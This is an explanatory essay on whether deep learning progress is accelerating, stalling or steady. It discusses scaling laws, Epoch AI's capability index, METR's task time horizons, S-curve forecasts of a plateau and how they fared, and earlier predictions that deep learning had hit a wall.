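# Is deep learning progress accelerating, stalling or steady, and how much does GPU supply matter?

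## What would it mean for progress to accelerate, stall or hold steady?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn from examples. The program is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Training begins with random strengths. A language model receives part of a sentence and predicts the next word, and a correction procedure then adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds (trillions of words, for the largest models), the same network can translate, write software or solve mathematics problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built with deep learning. People disagree about whether its progress is accelerating, stalling or holding steady, and part of the disagreement is about what those words mean.

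Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers. The individual multiplications can be done at the same time, which suits a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel and was first sold for video games. People in the field often use "GPU" to include other chips that train and run AI models, such as Google's TPUs, and that broader meaning is the useful one for discussing supply.

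Compute means either an amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication), or the capacity to do it. AI companies use training compute for the final training of a model, experiment compute to try out research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models.

The link between compute and performance is the scaling law. Researchers who trained similar networks at many sizes found that the prediction error falls as a power of the training compute:

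L = E + A × F^(−p)

Here L is the error, F is the training compute, and E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit the constants A and p to the data, and p is small. If p is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 21%. Cutting what remains of it by another 21% takes a hundred times the original compute, and a third such cut takes a thousand times.

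So each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Buying 10,000 GPUs doubles the capacity of a lab that has 10,000, but adds only a tenth to that of a lab that has 100,000. For gains to keep arriving at regular intervals, compute has to grow exponentially, unless better methods get more out of the same compute.

### Two yardsticks

A benchmark, the usual test of a model, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, most often the percentage the model gets right. A frontier model is one at or near the best in the world when it is released, and the frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date.

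No single benchmark can follow the frontier for long. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with a thousand questions of similar difficulty picks up small differences between models near that level but almost none elsewhere, while a test with widely varying difficulties covers a wider range of models but gives noisier results. A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model.

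Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that every model has one capability number C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores about 88%, and a model one unit below it about 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the paper that meant 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both.

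Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding ten to every C and every D leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-5 Pro set the frontier at 150.3 in October 2025. GPT-5.1 did not raise it the next month, scoring 149.6, but Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 five days later. The scores are estimates with some uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in that table, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so its lead of less than a point over GPT-5.5 Pro is weak evidence that it is more capable.

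The other main measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent (a model with tools and permission to act over many steps) then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

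A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people without background knowledge of the project, so they are closer to a new hire's times than to an experienced colleague's. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

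### Hours, doublings and the shape of the curve

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. On a chart of plain hours, a constant seven-month doubling looks like a dramatic upward sweep. Here are three imaginary histories that start out the same:

| Months elapsed | Doubles every 7 months | Gains 1 hour every 7 months | Doubles in ever less time |
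|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| On an axis of hours | bends upward | straight | bends upward |
| On a logarithmic axis | straight | flattens | bends upward |

The history that doubles every seven months gains one hour, then two, then four, so it accelerates when measured in hours. But its doubling time is constant, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height. The history that gains a regular hour is steady when measured in hours, but its second doubling takes twice as long as its first.

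By these yardsticks, exponential growth at a constant doubling time is *steady* progress. *Acceleration* means that the doubling time shortens, and a slowdown means that it lengthens. On the ECI, steady progress adds the same number of points each year, and acceleration means a steeper slope. A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend line changes slope. A surge is a period in which the measure rises clearly faster than its long-run average, and a plateau is one in which it rises clearly slower. A stall is a plateau on which the frontier hardly moves.

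One reason to measure progress in doublings rather than minutes is that an exponential curve fits the data much better than the straight-line and hyperbolic curves METR tried on models from 2019 to March 2025. Another is that minutes give implausible results. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If minutes measured capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On the 80% time horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as everything before it, which is still hard to believe. Lewis suggests that the exponential may reflect how difficulty affects the time a task takes. Psychologists find that the time people spend on test items multiplies as the items get harder, so each doubling of task length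 may correspond to a roughly equal step in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues found a linear relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so steady growth on Epoch's index can correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, about 5 points on the ECI corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, if the frontier gained 10 points a year, the time horizon would double every six months.

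Within a family of models that share one training recipe, Ho and colleagues model capability as a constant plus k times the natural logarithm of training compute. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on the paper's own scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. The evidence is thin, with only four models per family and k ranging from 0.12 to 0.20. But if the logarithmic form is right, even linear growth on the ECI requires exponential growth in some underlying input, such as training compute.

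### Does capability have a unit?

All of this assumes that a step on the scale means the same amount of improvement wherever it falls, just as the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. A pupil who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. Similarly, benchmarks can rank models, but a ranking isn't enough to tell whether progress is getting faster or slower, because that requires comparing the sizes of two steps.

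*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model gains 20 percentage points, it solves 60 more problems. Its developers may have found a training method that improves mathematical ability in general, or the model may have learned one skill that solves 60 fairly similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, and the only way to distinguish them is to examine the problems themselves.

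Combining many benchmarks doesn't obviously fix this. In the ECI, a logistic curve determines how much capability separates a score of 27% from one of 88%, and the choice of that curve is a convention. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, which fitted the data about as well (an R², the share of variation explained, of 0.868 against 0.864). He grants that this change would mostly affect the finer differences between models and leave the overall trend alone. The method of Ho and colleagues also put the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had felt that the earlier jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggested sparse early data and the many releases in between as explanations. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps were artefacts of the modelling.

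A single number is also probably not enough to measure progress. The *ADELE technical blog* lists different studies that found one, two or three underlying factors in the abilities of language models. If there are several, an index can change slope because its mix of tests has shifted towards what the newest models do best.

Time horizons use a real unit, minutes of human working time, but difficulty for AI need not rise evenly with it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found almost no increase in difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes, and a close to linear relation elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold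 increases. If models improved at a steady pace, their time horizons would grow quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly afterwards, so progress would appear to slow down.

The best reply is that the measures agree with each other and hold up on new data. Ho and colleagues fitted the line between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models, kept the rest for validation, and reported an R² of 0.85. Any two measures that rise over time will agree to some extent, but the single benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of only 0.62, so the combined index does seem to capture something that its parts miss. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) takes the clarity of METR's trend across very different kinds of task as a sign that it measures something real. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the long-run doubling time stayed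 at 196 days when METR enlarged its task suite, although the comparison reused the old estimates for the three earliest models.

Trends on the scale have also had some predictive success. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier's trend from the start of September 2024, and the forecast was only slightly below the following year's results. They chose that date to make the test hard, because it fell just before the appearance of reasoning models, which are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before they answer. It would be a little surprising for straight lines to continue this well if the intervals on the scale were pure convention.

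But agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share flaws. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* offers a rough guess that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent data points. Lewis thinks one artefact could explain why the ECI and the time horizon both bend upward in 2024. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes in the ECI average about 1.5 times those of earlier ones, so they separate models more sharply. METR's suite has a similar break between very short software actions and longer tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so a small difference in the success rate per step can make a large difference over the whole task. Raising that rate from 98% to 99% raises the chance of completing 50 steps in a row from 36% to 61%. Models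 that improved at an even pace would therefore seem to speed up as they moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive, which seems right. We would also see sharper benchmarks if the models really did start improving faster and the index corrected for the change in tests, as its slope parameter is supposed to do. He did not refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone, reasoning that thinner data could hide a real bend as easily as a false one.

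The objection weakens some claims more than others. The claim that the length of software task models complete half the time now doubles every four months instead of every seven is true or false for a given set of tasks, whatever intelligence turns out to be. It is less secure as a claim about capability in general. We can identify a complete stall without a unit of capability. If new models stop beating old ones on tests that still have headroom, progress is flat on every scale that preserves the models' order. Acceleration is harder to establish, especially when the change in slope is modest, because slightly stretching one part of the scale can create or remove the bend.

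## Why might progress come in surges and plateaus?

A real change in the pace of progress can be temporary. If deep learning advances through occasional discoveries, progress should be fast in some years and slow in others, even if the long-run average rate never changes. A forecast based on only one of those years would then be wrong.

### The case for lumpy progress

The argument starts from the claim that gains from a single method follow an S-curve. They come slowly while few people know how to use it, speed up as people find the easy improvements, and slow again as further improvements take more work and bring less. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) tracked the best error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The rate reached 0.4% within five years and took another fifteen to reach 0.21%. This is weak evidence, because any method's error rate would flatten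 out as it neared zero. Speech recognition is a better example. Progress on conversational speech was levelling off until 2011, when systems using deep neural networks brought a sudden jump.

New methods also arrive irregularly. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks behind today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s; networks with several layers in 1967; modern deep learning in 2010; the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2017; chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022; and models that reason before they answer in 2024. The gaps range from two to 43 years. Another historian would choose different landmarks, but it's hard to imagine an evenly spaced list.

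The inputs also arrive unevenly. Chips come in generations, GPUs are delivered in batches, and a company's largest training run takes months and yields nothing to release until it ends. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. A company that kept to this trend with one big run every 18 months would use about eight times as much compute each time, and its best model would not improve between runs.

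Together, these premises imply that the total rises quickly while the newest method is young and slowly while everyone waits for the next one. People have said this about deep learning for years. *Progress in AI seems like it's accelerating*, a 2017 post on a California State University (CSUN) blog, warned of a possible plateau because nearly every AI advance depended on one breakthrough that was three decades old. In *Where Are We in AI*, the investor Tunguz gives his impression that machine learning is a series of S-curves, but concedes that nobody knows how long or steep the curves are.

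Other technologies have also advanced in surges and plateaus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), three or four generations of engine raised the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last of them reached its limit. The record for the longest bridge span did not rise for 45 years after 1937. AI Impacts, a research project that collects such histories, suggests that progress often stops when engineers have found the best version of a basic design and restarts when somebody introduces a different one.

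The most careful evidence for deep learning comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who changed or removed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. For most components, the compute needed rose by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move to the transformer from the LSTM (its predecessor in language modelling), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at that small scale.

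Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. At those budgets, two innovations made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale: the transformer and a corrected rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. They conclude that algorithmic progress looks "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

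That 88% depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest network had 29 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), and their results stop at 2023. They reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Many small innovations could explain the difference, but even if they explained all of it, the two big ones would still account for about 70% of the total.

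### The same discoveries can look lumpy or smooth

How uneven the total becomes depends on something the argument leaves open, which is how long each method takes to pay out. Suppose that every new method is eventually worth 10 points on some index and that one arrives every two years. Progress then averages 5 points a year in all cases. If a method is halfway through its gains at time t₀, its contribution by time t is

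gain = 10 / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/s))

This is a logistic curve, and the scale s, in years, sets how stretched out it is. Adding up the curves gives the following pace:

| Scale s | Time a method takes to go from 10% to 90% of its gain | Fastest pace, points a year | Slowest pace, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 years | 1.1 years | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 years | 3.3 years | 5.1 | 4.9 |

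A single method improves fastest at its midpoint, where it adds 10/(4s) points a year. With a scale s of 0.25, that is 10 points a year. A year later, the method is nearly exhausted and its successor has barely started, so each adds only about 0.7 points a year. With a scale of 0.75, the same method peaks at just 3.3 points a year, but the methods immediately before and after it are then adding about 0.8 each, and older and newer ones add a little more. The total stays close to 5 points a year, with variation too small to notice on a chart.

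The size and spacing of discoveries are the same in every row of the table. So smooth progress doesn't rule out big discoveries, and a surge doesn't necessarily mean that discoveries have become more frequent.

But progress stays smooth only if new methods keep arriving. If one were missing from the 0.75 case, the field would wait four years instead of two, and the pace in the middle of the gap would fall to about 1.8 points a year. About 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index went with one doubling of the time horizon, so each of these hypothetical methods would quadruple the time horizon, and missing one would matter a lot.

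### A plateau with a date

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used this kind of reasoning to make a forecast. They fitted two statistical models to METR's time horizons for the 15 AI models that had set the frontier, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

The simpler model is a single S-curve, with the time horizon as a logistic function of the release date. Its estimated inflection point, where growth in hours per month stops rising and starts to fall, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared in February 2026. METR had also fitted an S-curve in the paper that introduced time horizons, and found an inflection point far in the future.

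Ge and colleagues don't state their curve's ceiling, but it's easy to bound. A logistic curve is symmetric, so it levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date and had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to that point can't rise much above four and a half hours.

Their other model splits capability into two components:

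time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning component applies only to models trained to reason. Each component follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. The fit puts the base curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's at 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from base models were slowing when reasoning models arrived, and gains from reasoning kept the total rising. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

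The paper also includes a theorem about the product of k S-curves whose inflections are equally spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, continues to grow quickly but at a declining rate until the last, and then levels off. This formalizes the claim that staggered technologies can look like one exponential. Ge and colleagues reasonably conclude that extending METR's trend means implicitly predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving.

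However, the theorem is a poor model of a surge because it has every component growing exponentially from the start, so reasoning contributes years before it was invented. On a logarithmic axis, the product of these components is steepest at the start and then only flattens, so it can't accelerate in the sense of a shorter doubling time. The fitted model avoids this problem because its reasoning term starts only when reasoning models appear.

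Ge and colleagues measured the fit on the same 15 AI models they had used to fit the curves. The mean squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-component model and 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted each curve to minimise something different and their two-component model has more parameters than METR's exponential. Most of their argument relies on the two-component model, so it is a little awkward that it fits so much worse than the single S-curve.

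Another problem is that squared errors in plain minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest models. A curve that is 10% off for GPT-5 misses by about 14 minutes and adds 188 to the sum of squares, while one that doubles GPT-4's actual time horizon of 4 minutes adds only 16. The date of the inflection therefore depends on a handful of models from 2024 and 2025, whose time horizons fall in a range where METR had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

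Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, but say that continued exponential growth is plausible too. The conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still say in its abstract that they are not offering a rigorous forecast.

### The forecast against later models

The next frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, arrived almost immediately. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, more than twice the ceiling of the single S-curve.

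That figure is uncertain. It drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The figure drops to 9 hours if METR counts every task under 15 minutes as a success, because odd failures on trivial tasks otherwise flatten the fitted curve. METR had also enlarged its task suite since Ge and colleagues used it, and changing the tasks can move a model's value considerably. One might still have argued about the ceiling if the figure had been 7 hours 11 minutes on a different set of tasks.

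In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. After that result, no sensible reading of the data supports the argument that progress in time horizons had passed its inflection point in June 2025.

The forecasts of continued exponential growth were probably too low as well. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes every seven months gives only about four hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. A METR researcher published predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in mid-January, and wrote the following month that those about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

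The two-component model is harder to judge. Its predictions for early 2026 were clearly too low, since they were close to METR's exponential. But there are no good measurements for testing its most distinctive prediction, a plateau after July 2026. METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

The stacked S-curve account can fit any result if its supporters may add a curve whenever the old ones fall short. For example, they could say that another S-curve has begun, perhaps from a new way of training agents, and they may be right. But to turn the account into a forecast, they have to specify in advance which components exist and when each will run out.

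### Why the inflection is so hard to see coming

The failure has less to do with the particular curve than with S-curves in general. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain it with the equation behind the logistic curve. If y is the current level, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate, then y grows at the rate

k × (1 − y/L)

Early on, y is a tiny fraction of the ceiling L, and growth is nearly exponential. Suppose time horizons initially double every seven months. At 5% of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened to only 7.4 months. At a quarter of the ceiling it is 9.3 months, and at the inflection, halfway up, it is 14. Distinguishing 7.4 months from seven requires very clean data, and METR's confidence intervals often reach a factor of two in each direction, so early data help estimate the growth rate k but provide almost no information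 about L.

Predicting a plateau is even harder if the slowdown isn't logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are perfectly exponential up to half their ceiling and only then start to bend. Curves with quite different ceilings are identical before the bend, so no one could tell them apart even with infinite noise-free data from that period. Fitting a logistic curve to such data still produces an inflection date, but the date comes from the choice of curve.

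The errors also tend to place the inflection too early. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted the curve as new cases came in, and the estimated inflection moved later along with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Since Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, forecasters have repeatedly put the peak close to the date of their own forecast. Astral Codex Ten's "hall of fame" of such mistakes puts the Pennsylvania fit first, with UN projections of birth rates and forecasts of solar power in the next two places.

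A turning point is much easier to identify after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a chain of S-curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which came in two waves. The method could detect the three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. But epidemiologists had new case counts every few days, while Ge and colleagues had 15 models spanning nearly seven years. With data that sparse, the comparable delay for AI would probably be many months.

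Knowing the ceiling from another source would help predict where progress will level off. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that such knowledge can establish the maximum even when the turning point remains uncertain. An engineer could work out how fast a ramjet can fly, but nobody has a similar calculation for reasoning models.

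Astral Codex Ten proposes assuming, when we don't know when a trend will end, that it will last about as long again as it already has. For a trend that began in 2019, that means another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The rule has the advantage of not relying on a supposed inflection in the data, but it is very sensitive to the starting date. If the relevant trend began in early 2024, the same formula gives nearly even odds that it ends within two years.

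### Why the surges might average out

The opposing view is that although single methods run out, there are so many of them that overall progress stays steady. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *A Bear Case* remarks that it is hard to name any one algorithmic improvement as the key to modern language models. If progress comes from many small tweaks, the law of large numbers smooths it out. Suppose that improvements worth 0.1 points each arrive at random, 50 a year on average. The yearly gain will then usually be between 4.3 and 5.7 points. If improvements worth 10 points each arrive at random, one every two years on average, the long-run pace is the same, but about six years in ten will have no improvement.

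This works only if the improvements are independent of each other. If they all depend on the same new cluster of GPUs, they arrive together, no matter how many there are.

Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gain to two innovations, which seems to count against the averaging view. But their experiments also suggest another way for progress to be smooth, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A method like this keeps producing gains for years after its invention, as long as compute keeps growing, so its curve in the terms of the worked example is very wide.

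Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent regularity of algorithmic progress may come from regular growth in compute. This seems to me the most convincing explanation of why the trend is fairly straight even though discoveries are rare, but the evidence comes from small networks and doesn't cover reasoning models.

Competition also smooths progress at the frontier. If one company does a big training run every 18 months, compute jumps eightfold each time. If four such companies happen to space their runs evenly, the frontier instead rises by about 1.7 times every four and a half months.

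### What data would tell the two apart

Looking for alternating fast and slow years is the obvious test for surges and plateaus, but a weak one. In the most uneven version of the worked example, the best year brings 7.7 points and the worst 2.3, a difference of 5.4. On Epoch's index, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points to each side. If two scores have independent errors of that size, the gain between them is uncertain by more than 4 points either way. One fast year followed by a slow one would therefore prove little, and observing several two-year cycles would take most of a decade. Even then, the unevenness could come from the tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

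Data on the separate components would better distinguish these explanations. The two-component model implies that base capability has been slowing since November 2024, so researchers could test successive AI models with reasoning switched off. If those scores kept rising at the rate seen before November 2024, the two-component model would be wrong, regardless of the trend in total capability. This test is imperfect because training a model to reason may also improve its answers with reasoning switched off. AI companies could also repeat the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues at full size, removing one innovation at a time from a current model. The stacked S-curve view predicts that one or two removals would undo most of the latest gain, whereas the averaging view predicts that no single removal would make much difference.

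Forecasts also need a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares candidate curves by how well they predict data they haven't seen, the kind of test that Ge and colleagues ask for but had too few models to run. A stack of S-curves could be tested this way if forecasters fixed the number of curves and their dates beforehand. Testing forecasts of time horizons would also require a new set of tasks, many of them well over 16 hours long, with enough at each length that a few research-engineering problems can't move the result by five hours.

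## What followed when observers said deep learning had stalled?

Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau from the shape of a curve. Most other people who predicted one cited the cost of training, the mistakes models make, or a new product that disappointed them. Several of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### The price of a lower error rate

The most quantitative claim came from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They searched 1,058 papers on image recognition, object detection, translation and two other tasks, and estimated how much extra compute had accompanied each improvement.

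Some of that computation is hard to avoid. In statistical theory, a model's error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes four times the data. The networks Thompson and colleagues considered also need more parameters as the data grow. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so halving the error multiplies it by at least 4 × 4 = 16.

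Real systems did much worse. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph, compute rose with about the 14th power of performance, counting the chips and hours that went into training. Halving the error then takes 2^14, or about 16,000, times the compute. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as this power law but gave very different forecasts. At 2020 prices, the two curves put the cost of training at:

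| ImageNet error | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $100 billion | $10^19 |
| 1% | $10^20 | $10^112 |

The world produces about $10^14 of goods and services a year. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that deep learning's performance would stagnate unless researchers made it far more efficient. Past improvements in algorithms had been worth a tenfold increase in compute every three years. At that rate, they would take 15 years to provide the 100,000-fold gain needed for an error of 5%.

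In a 2021 article for IEEE Spectrum, the same researchers noted that extending recent gains would bring the ImageNet error down to 5% by 2025. The error didn't fall that far. Google's CoCa model reached 9.0% in 2022, and later models improved on it only a little. The forecast has held up in that sense, but cost may not be the reason. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels in the ImageNet test images are wrong, so a model that named every object correctly would still have a measured error of about 6%.

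Object detection, in which a program finds and names the objects in a picture, is a better test, and the forecast failed badly on it. The best error on the COCO benchmark had been 46.7%, and the power law implied that reaching 30% would take a billion times the compute. By November 2021, Microsoft's Swin Transformer V2 had cut the error to 36.9%. On the same curve, that improvement should have taken about 60,000 times the compute and cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than anyone was spending on object detection.

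Thompson and colleagues forecast only what would happen "along current trends", and a better network design is the kind of solution they had called for. They were less prepared for how much companies would be willing to pay. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) quotes Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, as saying that GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than three years after the warning. The same spending overtook a 2022 forecast that chip supply and cost would slow the field.

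### Marcus's wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known version of the claim in March 2022, in an essay for the magazine Nautilus titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. His evidence was mostly that language models were unreliable. They wrote fluently but made things up, and he didn't think larger ones would stop. He pointed out that scaling laws describe how well a network predicts words, which isn't the same as understanding them, and that these laws were only observations and might not hold forever. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

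Marcus didn't name a benchmark, so his claim is hard to test. A reasonable stand-in is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The best published result when he wrote was 60%, from DeepMind's Gopher. A year later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which removed two thirds of the remaining errors. Even if MMLU is a poor test of understanding, that improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field had hit a wall.

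Marcus has a much better case on reliability. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. AI agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks, and robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

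But models can improve at a task and still be weak at it. On OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate an ordinary computer, the success rate rose from about 12% to 66.3%, so agents still fail about one time in three. Researchers also keep replacing easy tests with harder ones, which can make the failure rate look unchanged while the tasks become much more demanding.

### Orion and the limits of pre-training

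In November 2024, doubts came from inside the companies about pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* covered the reports as they appeared. OpenAI employees had told The Information that Orion, the company's next big model, was better than its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said that it might not be better at coding at all. A shortage of high-quality text was the suggested explanation. Companies were supplementing it with text written by older models, and the new model was turning out too similar to them.

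Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at other companies too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years the most influential advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Marcus told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

None of these people was neutral. Altman needed investors to believe in further progress. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money and computing power than its rivals, so it stood to gain if scaling stopped working.

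An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had seen no deviation from scaling laws. The spokesperson and Sutskever could both have been right, though their statements seem to conflict. Under the scaling law, with the exponent p at 0.1, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about 37% of the removable error, and a tenfold increase removes about 21%. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the tenfold step is exactly half as large. A company used to hundredfold steps would be disappointed by a tenfold one even if the law held perfectly.

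Nobody had enough GPUs to increase training compute another hundredfold. Sevilla estimated that training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need up to a million GPUs, while the largest known cluster, Elon Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000. He also pointed out that GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3. On that schedule, GPT-4's successor wasn't due until December 2025. So the comparison that made Orion look like a failure was rather unfair. Orion's reported weakness in coding is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI badly wanted to improve coding.

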